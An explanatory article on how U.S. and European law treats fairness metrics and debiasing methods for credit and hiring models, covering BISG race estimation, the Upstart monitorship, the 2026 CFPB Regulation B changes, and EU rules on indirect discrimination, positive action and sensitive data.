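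Most lenders do not know their applicants' race. Mortgage applicants may disclose it, but Regulation B generally stops other lenders from asking. In 2014 the CFPB described how it estimated race in its own investigations, and many lenders took this as tacit permission to do the same. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

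P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the applicant's area. Suppose, with invented figures and only two groups, that 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6) = 80%. In a neighborhood with 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 white Americans, the estimate for the same surname would be 14%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

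Mistakes in these estimates often make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 53% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.88. Suppose also that 80% of the applicants BISG labels Black are Black, and 95% of those it labels white are white. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the lender will measure approval rates of 59.7% and 54.4%, a ratio of 0.91. A lender that investigates only ratios below 0.90 would not investigate this gap.

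The mistakes can also exaggerate a gap in approval rates. BISG tends to label Black applicants in mostly white neighborhoods as white. If those applicants earn more than other Black applicants, the applicants it does label Black will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and their approval rate will be lower.

BISG does not estimate disability, and its estimates for some racial groups are too unreliable to use. Black, Bogen and colleagues also report that because regulators accept BISG, lenders have less reason to collect accurate data, even where the law lets them.

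These errors matter more if a lender trains a model on the estimates. A penalty on the gap between estimated groups rewards the model for approving people with certain surnames and addresses. This will help some white people in mostly Black neighborhoods and do less to help Black people who live elsewhere.

### What lenders measure

Lenders usually begin by reviewing a model's inputs. They remove race and anything that obviously stands in for it, and some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Models that approve or price loans then get a disparate impact test. For approvals, lenders commonly use the adverse impact ratio. For interest rates or scores, they use the standardized mean difference:

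SMD = (group A's average − group B's average) ÷ standard deviation across all applicants

If Black borrowers pay 21% on average, white borrowers pay 19%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the SMD is 0.4. Like the ratio, the SMD is a version of demographic parity, since it compares outcomes without accounting for who would have repaid.

One lawyer's institution uses a test closer to calibration. It compares the default rates that a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates, and treats the model as low risk if the predicted gap between the groups is no wider than the past gap. This can show that the model does not overpredict defaults for one group, at least by the lender's records, but not whether another model would approve more Black borrowers at the same risk, which is what matters at the last step of a disparate impact case.

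### Dropping inputs, and the wall around race

When a test finds a gap, most lenders in the study use "drop-one" analysis. They remove one input, retrain the model, record its accuracy and the gap, then put the input back and try the next. This can work for a model with a dozen inputs. In a model with hundreds, other inputs usually carry much of the same information, so removing one changes little. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. A few firms instead train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

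Business executives, not the fair lending team, usually decide how much performance to give up for fairness, and some accept no loss. A common measure of performance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the share of defaulters a model would reject and the share of good borrowers it would reject. A model that rejects 70% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers at its best cutoff has a KS of 0.50. One vendor described modelers who would refuse to replace such a model with an alternative that had a KS of 0.49.

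The same vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates such a loss as a model ages will struggle to argue that a smaller loss is unacceptable in exchange for narrowing a racial gap.

Lenders that keep demographic data from their modelers have a separate team test for disparities, and at some firms the modelers may not see the results. One engineer described modelers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another institution gives modelers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it because after 150 tries they could in effect work out the demographics. The limit also means they can test fewer models for bias.

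The wall between model developers and demographic data is one reason few lenders use fairness penalties or adversarial training. Their lawyers fear that using race to build a model is disparate treatment, and regulators never clearly approved it. Black, Bogen and colleagues think this fear is overstated. Most interviewees believed that complex models need the newer methods, and one engineer's firm had found adversarial networks "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis. Others varied a model's inputs and settings and used demographic data only to compare the finished versions. One firm's legal department readily approved that approach because it kept race out of training itself.

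Much of the work goes into a memo for examiners that lists a model's inputs, performance, test results and alternatives, and explains why the lender rejected any of those alternatives. One engineer saw a large difference between firms that want to show they are trying and firms that want to find a better model. A lawyer at another institution said it often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because nobody was sure what the tests would change.

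### Upstart and the cost of accuracy

Upstart, an online lending platform, let outsiders test a working credit model and publish the results. Its models help partner banks decide whom to approve and what interest rate to charge, partly using data on borrowers' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that such data put graduates of historically Black colleges at a disadvantage. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports the firm's main findings.

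The monitor found no sign that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race or sex. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, a threshold the monitor had chosen as more cautious than four-fifths. The monitor then tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and found a model with a smaller gap that it thought would probably have been a viable replacement. Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

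Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Upstart tests a model on several parts of its data and averages the errors. The monitor calculated that this average was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and proposed to accept any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. Upstart instead compares the two models directly on each part of the data. These invented figures show how the two methods can lead to different results.

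| Part of the data | Original model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 | 480 | 8 |
| 2 | 486 | 495 | 9 |
| 3 | 500 | 508 | 8 |
| 4 | 514 | 521 | 7 |
| 5 | 528 | 536 | 8 |
| Average | 500 | 508 | 8 |

The alternative is only 8 points worse on average, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it is worse on every part. Upstart's method better establishes that one model is less accurate, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference would matter once the models were in use.

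The monitor had some evidence that the fairer model's loss of accuracy might not persist on later loans. It trained an original and a fairer model on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the original's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of that data. The test was not fully independent, because the monitor had used later data to choose the fairer model's inputs.

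However, the result under the monitor's rule depends partly on how many tests are run. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and the alternative in the table would fail even though the model had not changed. Upstart's own practice suggests a firmer minimum for what counts as an important loss. The company usually does not replace a model for a gain of less than one point, so it could hardly call a loss of that size important.

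According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but not this one. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that lenders who demand exactly equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, which would make testing "window-dressing".

Upstart said it had developed a form of adversarial debiasing, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart planned to use the method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold from hiring, or when a model overpredicted defaults for a group with a significant disparity. For other ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would keep its older, weaker search method because of the cost.

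### Earnest and the cost of not testing

On July 10, 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to assess its AI models and manual underwriting for discriminatory effects, and that both risked harming Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

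Earnest's process had three stages, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), and "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early. Tuning the final model could not have helped those applicants. The same problem arose in *Connecticut v. Teal*, where balanced promotions did not excuse a test that had already excluded people.

The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance instead of a court order, so no judge decided whether the models were unlawful. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure. The National Law Review reports that the claims rested on both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act. The state can still use its own statute, whatever the CFPB says about the federal one.

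### The April 2026 rule

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended disparate impact, or the "effects test" from *Griggs*, to apply to credit. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB replaced that passage with a statement that the Act does not provide for the test. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and according to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concluded that these words do not refer to an action's effects.

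The new commentary still covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, quotes the full text. Because the commentary includes "advantaging", it could cover a lender that debiased its model by choosing inputs or weights to approve more Black applicants, even if the finished model has no field for race.

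One of Upstart's earlier changes shows the risk. Its model grouped colleges by their graduates' income, but Upstart adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. If graduates of those colleges earned $50,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned $60,000, the model would treat one of those colleges whose graduates earned $55,000 like another college whose graduates earned $66,000, because each is 10% above its group's average. The adjustment uses a college's racial makeup and not the applicant's race, but a federal official could now ask whether Upstart meant to help applicants of a particular race.

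The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which the statute allows as an exception to its ban on discrimination. Lenders use these programs to offer credit to people who would otherwise be refused or pay more. A for-profit lender could once limit a program to people of a particular race or sex. During the monitoring, Upstart proposed a program that would use applicants' census tracts to offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

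For-profit lenders may no longer define a special-purpose credit program by race, color, national origin or sex. A bank therefore cannot use such a program to justify separate approval cutoffs by race. If for-profit lenders use another protected attribute, they must show for each borrower that, without the program, the person would not have received credit because of that attribute. NCLC says the requirements for nonprofit programs have not changed. The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on designing these programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

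The federal housing department, HUD, has been investigating Wells Fargo's existing programs to expand homeownership among households of color. On November 18, 2026, a group of states wrote to the bank to oppose the investigation, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026).

### The lawsuits over the rule

On May 27, 2026, two fair housing and community groups and two companies sued over the rule in federal court in Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) names the companies as BLDS, which analyzes data for lenders and others, and SolasAI, which develops software. BLDS was part of the Upstart monitor's team, and Relman Colfax represents the plaintiffs, so both have a professional interest in whether lenders keep testing.

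The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit on October 29. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed it in that state.

The CFPB has a serious textual argument. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for words about the consequences of an action, not only the reasons for it. Title VII bars practices that "adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, but the credit statute has no similar phrase. NCLC replies that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the *Griggs* approach, and that Congress later amended the statute several times without rejecting it. That history is good evidence of what Congress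 expected, but it may not persuade the present Supreme Court, which, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, could well agree with the CFPB.

### Which laws still cover disparate impact?

Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, so a rejected applicant can still argue that the credit statute covers disparate impact. But the statute protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could invoke that protection for decisions it made after July 21.

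The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home repairs. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court decision that allows disparate-impact claims under the act. The act generally doesn't reach credit cards, car loans, student loans or unsecured personal loans, so applicants for those may need to bring disparate-impact claims under state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

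New Jersey's December 2025 disparate-impact rule may be the most demanding for mortgage lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that, according to the association, the rule requires a lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas federal law leaves that proof to the plaintiff. If the association is right, a New Jersey lender needs a record of its search for less discriminatory alternatives before anyone sues.

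The association also says a claimant can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not have to show that a gap is statistically significant. A lender could then equalize approval rates among its applicants and still face a claim about people who never applied. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it.

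### What a lender could defend today

| Method | Before federal officials | Before a state agency or a mortgage plaintiff | Most useful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating race only to test the model | Lawful | Helpful, unless the lender finds a gap and ignores it | Test results, with the likely error in the race estimates |
| Dropping an input that adds little accuracy | Defensible | A weak search if the model is complex | Accuracy and gap with and without the input |
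| Choosing among finished models by their gaps | Probably defensible, but untested under the new rule | The best evidence of a real search | A log of every candidate, and a tolerance set in advance |
| Reweighting old loan records | Risky without proof that the records are wrong | Helpful if it corrects a known error | Evidence of past bias in approvals or repayment data |
| Fairness penalty or adversary | High risk | Helps to narrow the gap, but applicants who lose loans could sue | Proof that safer methods failed |
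| Separate cutoffs or rates by race | Unlawful for a for-profit lender | Unlawful under federal law, even if it closes the gap | None that would justify it |

Before it sees any candidate models, a lender should also write down how much performance it will give up. Suppose its current model has a KS of 0.50 and an approval ratio of 0.88, and the search finds a model with a KS of 0.49 and a ratio of 0.93. If the lender's own policy lets KS fall by 5%, to 0.475, before it retrains a model, a plaintiff could use that policy to show that the fairer model was good enough. To justify rejecting the fairer model, the lender would need figures showing how much the 0.01 drop in KS would cost in defaults.

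## How does European law treat the same metrics and methods?

European Union law does not treat any fairness metric as a legal test either. As in the United States, a gap between groups is only initial evidence of discrimination, and an employer or lender can still justify the gap. But a European employer carries more of the burden of proof, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on race and ethnicity to train models.

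### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. It resembles disparate treatment, but the claimant does not have to prove intent, and the employer can rely only on exceptions written into legislation. Employers can sometimes justify treating people differently by age, but hardly ever by race or sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if the data supported it. A credit model that used sex as an input because women repaid more reliably would face the same objection.

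Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can objectively justify it. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor can apply this definition before a model has harmed anyone, because it covers a disadvantage that a practice *would* cause. Four EU directives contain these rules, and each member state writes them into its own law. In employment, the rules cover sex, race, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, but in lending they cover only sex and race.

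The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden then shifts to the employer, which can dispute the disparity or justify it. To justify it, the employer must pass the proportionality test by showing that the practice pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. For the résumé screener, finding people who can do the job is plainly a legitimate aim, and a validation study could show that the screener is an appropriate way to find them. Necessity is harder to prove. If the vendor's search had found candidate 2, the slightly less accurate model with less than half the gap, the employer would struggle to show that it needed the original. In Europe, the employer has to explain why it did not use such an alternative, whereas under Title VII the plaintiff has to find one and prove that it would work.

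Claimants still need evidence to reach that stage. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a judge could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information. *Danfoss* (1989) helps claimants more. The Court held that if workers cannot see how a pay system operates and women show that they earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An applicant rejected by a secret model could make much the same argument if she could find average figures for each group.

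### Why the Court of Justice sets no threshold

The European Court of Justice has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed its judgments in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) and found phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" where an American agency would give a ratio. A few judgments contain percentages. The Court presumed discrimination in one case where women made up 80% of the people a rule affected, and in two others where they made up 87% and 87.9%. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be too low.

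These percentages describe the people a rule harms, so they depend on how many women were in the pool. The résumé screener selects group B at only 0.70 times the rate of group A, but group B makes up just 36% of the rejected applicants (395 of 1,095), which looks harmless beside 80%.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court endorsed the better method of comparing the proportions of men and women who meet a requirement, instead of merely counting the people affected. The British rule at issue let workers claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a requirement that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough to indicate sex discrimination, but said a smaller gap could suffice if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. The House of Lords later found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but held that the government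 had justified the rule. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, so the four-fifths rule would not have flagged the gap.

Wachter and colleagues consider this vagueness deliberate. The directives must work in countries with different histories and minorities, and the acceptable disparity depends on the harm and on who suffers it. National courts therefore judge whether the figures are reliable and which population they should cover. The Court once rejected statistics on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. Judges can also find a disadvantage without statistics. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a preference for applicants who had done compulsory military service obviously disadvantaged women, since only men had to serve.

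Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and conclude that developers cannot fully automate fairness. A developer who builds one metric and one threshold into a model decides in advance who belongs in the comparison and how large a gap is acceptable, but those decisions are for a judge. This is a good argument against certifying a model as non-discriminatory throughout Europe, but a much weaker one against automated testing, since judges need figures and Wachter and colleagues want courts to receive the same statistics in every case.

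European claimants may also find it harder to rely on combinations of attributes. In *Parris* (2016), the Court held that a rule could not discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. The screener described earlier, which disadvantaged Black women despite equal rates by race and by sex, might therefore not count as discriminatory.

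### Conditional demographic disparity

The statistic that Wachter and colleagues propose for courts is conditional demographic disparity. The unconditional version compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the selections:

disparity = group's share of those rejected − group's share of those selected

Group B makes up 36% of the people the screener rejects and 26% of those it selects, so the disparity is ten percentage points. If both groups had the same selection rate, as demographic parity requires, the two shares would be equal.

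The conditional version makes the same calculation separately among people who are alike in some respect that might justify different treatment, such as experience if the employer says that experience explains the gap.

| Experience | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's share of those rejected | B's share of those selected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 240 of 600 | 60 of 150 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
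| Under five years | 60 of 400 | 45 of 350 | 47% | 43% | 4 points |
| Everyone | 300 of 1,000 | 105 of 500 | 36% | 26% | 10 points |

A common summary averages the gaps within the bands, weighted by number of applicants. Each band here has 750 people, so the average gap is two points. Experience accounts for most of the original gap, but the employer would still have to explain the four-point gap among less experienced applicants.

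The calculation cannot show whether experience is a legitimate reason. The job may need only two years of it, or group B may have less because other employers refused to hire its members. Grazioso and colleagues compare choosing such a factor to objective justification in law, and warn that conditioning on a proxy can mask a disparity. An employer could leave that choice to the court by reporting the figures both with and without the condition.

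The measure also shrinks when a minority is small, so a fixed threshold would protect small minorities least. If only 100 people from group B had applied and the screener had selected 21 of them, the selection rates would still be 30% and 21%, but the disparity would fall from ten points to under four.

### Metrics that preserve existing inequality

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration are bias preserving because they compare a model's output with the recorded outcomes and accept those outcomes as correct. Demographic parity is "bias transforming" because a model that perfectly copied unequal decisions would fail it. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, the paper classes 13 as bias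 preserving, two of them only if the model can predict perfectly without using the protected attribute.

They connect this distinction to the purpose of EU law, which they argue is to achieve both formal equality (treating like cases alike) and substantive equality (also removing the effects of past disadvantage). They think a court could presume discrimination if a company makes decisions with a bias-preserving metric where unjustified inequality already exists, so the company should have its justification ready. They do not consider such metrics unlawful and still recommend them for finding errors in a model.

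The step from the metric to the presumption is weak because a claimant challenges a practice for its effects, whatever statistic the developer chose to monitor. After tuning for equalized odds, the screener still has a five-point gap in selection rates. A claimant would rely on that gap, and could do so even if the developer had never considered equalized odds.

A metric's category also depends on what the developer conditions on. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds is a form of conditional parity, with the recorded outcome as the condition. If an employer conditioned on managers' past ratings, conditional parity would preserve the managers' bias too. Wachter and colleagues also warn that equal approval rates could harm a disadvantaged group by leading a lender to make loans that its members cannot repay, which would leave more of them bankrupt.

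Legal scholars disagree about how far companies must go to reduce inequality they did not cause. According to Wachter and colleagues, some scholars infer a limited duty to do so from the ban on indirect discrimination, but EU law has not yet established a general duty.

### When a proxy or a correction is direct discrimination

Wachter and colleagues expect most claims about algorithms to allege indirect discrimination, because models rely heavily on proxies. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenge that view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), arguing that some biased algorithms discriminate directly. If they are right, an employer that used such an algorithm could not use the defense of objective justification.

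The Court has already treated some proxies this way. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women could be refused for that reason. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian company had placed its electricity meters at least six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but less than two meters above the ground elsewhere. The Court said this could be direct discrimination if the district's ethnic makeup was the reason for the policy, even though the claimant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma.

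A model that marked people down for taking maternity leave would be close to *Dekker*. Looser proxies are harder to challenge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender required extra identification from car loan applicants born outside the EU. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself identify an ethnic group. By the same reasoning, a model that used postcodes would probably be safe from a direct discrimination claim, unless the developer had chosen the postcodes because of who lived there.

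This reading of direct discrimination can also cover debiasing. If a developer adds a fairness penalty to select more people from group B, an applicant from group A who loses a place can argue that they lost it because of their ethnic origin. Separate cutoffs for each group are direct discrimination on almost any reading. A developer who replaces biased ratings with a better measure of performance has a good argument against such a claim, much as in American law, because the change is meant to assess everyone more accurately. If a correction is meant only to move places between groups, the developer would probably have to rely on the rules about positive action.

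### Positive action

Positive action is the EU term for measures that help a disadvantaged group in order to achieve equality in practice. The directives allow member states to adopt such measures, so a private employer generally needs a national law that permits what it plans to do.

The leading cases concern women in public employment. The German state of Bremen gave a woman automatic priority over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected this rule because the priority was absolute and unconditional. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia that made an exception if reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favor. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give priority to a less qualified candidate.

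Group-specific cutoffs are very hard to defend under these cases, because the employer would automatically move 30 places to lower scorers from group B without considering anyone individually. A tie-break would be safer. If the employer had evidence that applicants within two points of each other were equally qualified, it could prefer those from group B, as long as a person considered each case and could decide otherwise.

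In one part of *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were underrepresented. An interview is a chance to compete for a job, so an employer acting under a similar law could defend parity in interviews more easily than parity in job offers. However, the Hesse rule helped only women who met the requirements of the post, and a parity constraint does not check whether candidates meet them. The Court has not yet decided how these cases apply to a penalty in training, where no individual receives automatic priority but the developer still aims for a result by group.

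### Britain's Equality Act

Britain's Equality Act 2010 draws on the same directives and has the same basic structure. The country's equality regulator says, in guidance quoted by Wachter and colleagues, that saving money is not enough to justify a disadvantage, and that an employer must have no alternative that would meet its aim "without too much difficulty". In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain *why* a test disadvantages their group, which helps anyone who challenges an opaque model. The Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if the candidates are equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 applicants as equally qualified because they had all passed its interview. A parity constraint that treated everyone above a low cutoff as equally qualified would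 have the same flaw. Public bodies must also consider equality in advance, and in *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias.

### Sensitive data

To tune a model for fairness on an attribute, a developer needs data about that attribute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. As Grazioso and colleagues note, sex and age are not on the list, so a developer who tunes for those two needs only an ordinary legal basis. In 2022 the Court held that the ban also covers data from which someone can infer a listed attribute, so a European lender that copied the American practice of guessing race from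 surnames would very probably need an exception. Consent is one exception, but it is unreliable in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse.

The EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception for bias correction, but it covered only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers, the organizations that use those systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A company that fine-tunes a general language model can therefore rely on it before anyone turns the model into a hiring tool. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that processing under the exception remain limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported,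 and the final text keeps that limit. The company must also meet six conditions.

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for the résumé screener's vendor |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work | It must explain why invented résumés were not enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security | It cannot freely reuse ethnicity data for other projects |
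| Strict, documented access controls | Only authorized staff may see the data |
| No transfer to other parties or access by them | It could hardly share the data with its clients |
| Deletion after correction, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first | It may no longer have the data when somebody sues |
| A record of why the processing was strictly necessary | It must write down its reasons |

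The condition on synthetic data could rule out a lot of processing. Karvonen and Marks needed only invented examples to correct the hiring models they tested. A developer that can do the same has little reason to use real applicants' ethnicity for the correction, though it may still need real data to check the result. The deletion rule is in tension with California's requirement that employers keep data on automated decisions for four years. A European vendor would be wise to keep its test results and a description of its method after deleting the individual records.

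Article 4a mentions "correction" as well as detection, so lawmakers evidently expected developers to use these data to change models. But the article only lifts a restriction in data protection law. A vendor that met all six conditions and then set separate cutoffs for ethnic groups would still have to show that the cutoffs were lawful despite *Kalanke*.

### What the AI Act asks of hiring and credit models

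Under the AI Act, most systems that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and mitigate them. They will also have to document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, design the system so that people can oversee it, and, where appropriate, tell deployers how well it performs for particular groups. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system. Lenders will have to assess a credit-scoring model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

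These duties would have applied from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 4a already applies, so developers can correct bias in the meantime.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Retraining an old screener with a fairness penalty to reduce the nine-point gap might count as a significant change and end the exemption, while a vendor that leaves the gap in place may never have to comply.

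An employer that adapts a general-purpose AI system for hiring can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias, and that both leave the choice to providers, standards bodies and discrimination law. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias, but apparently no standard under the AI Act yet requires a particular metric or threshold. An older international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes several metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds, without requiring any of them. Even if an officially recognized European standard did choose a metric, following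 that standard would only give a company a presumption that its system complies with the AI Act. A court hearing a discrimination claim would still ask whether the company could justify the gap.
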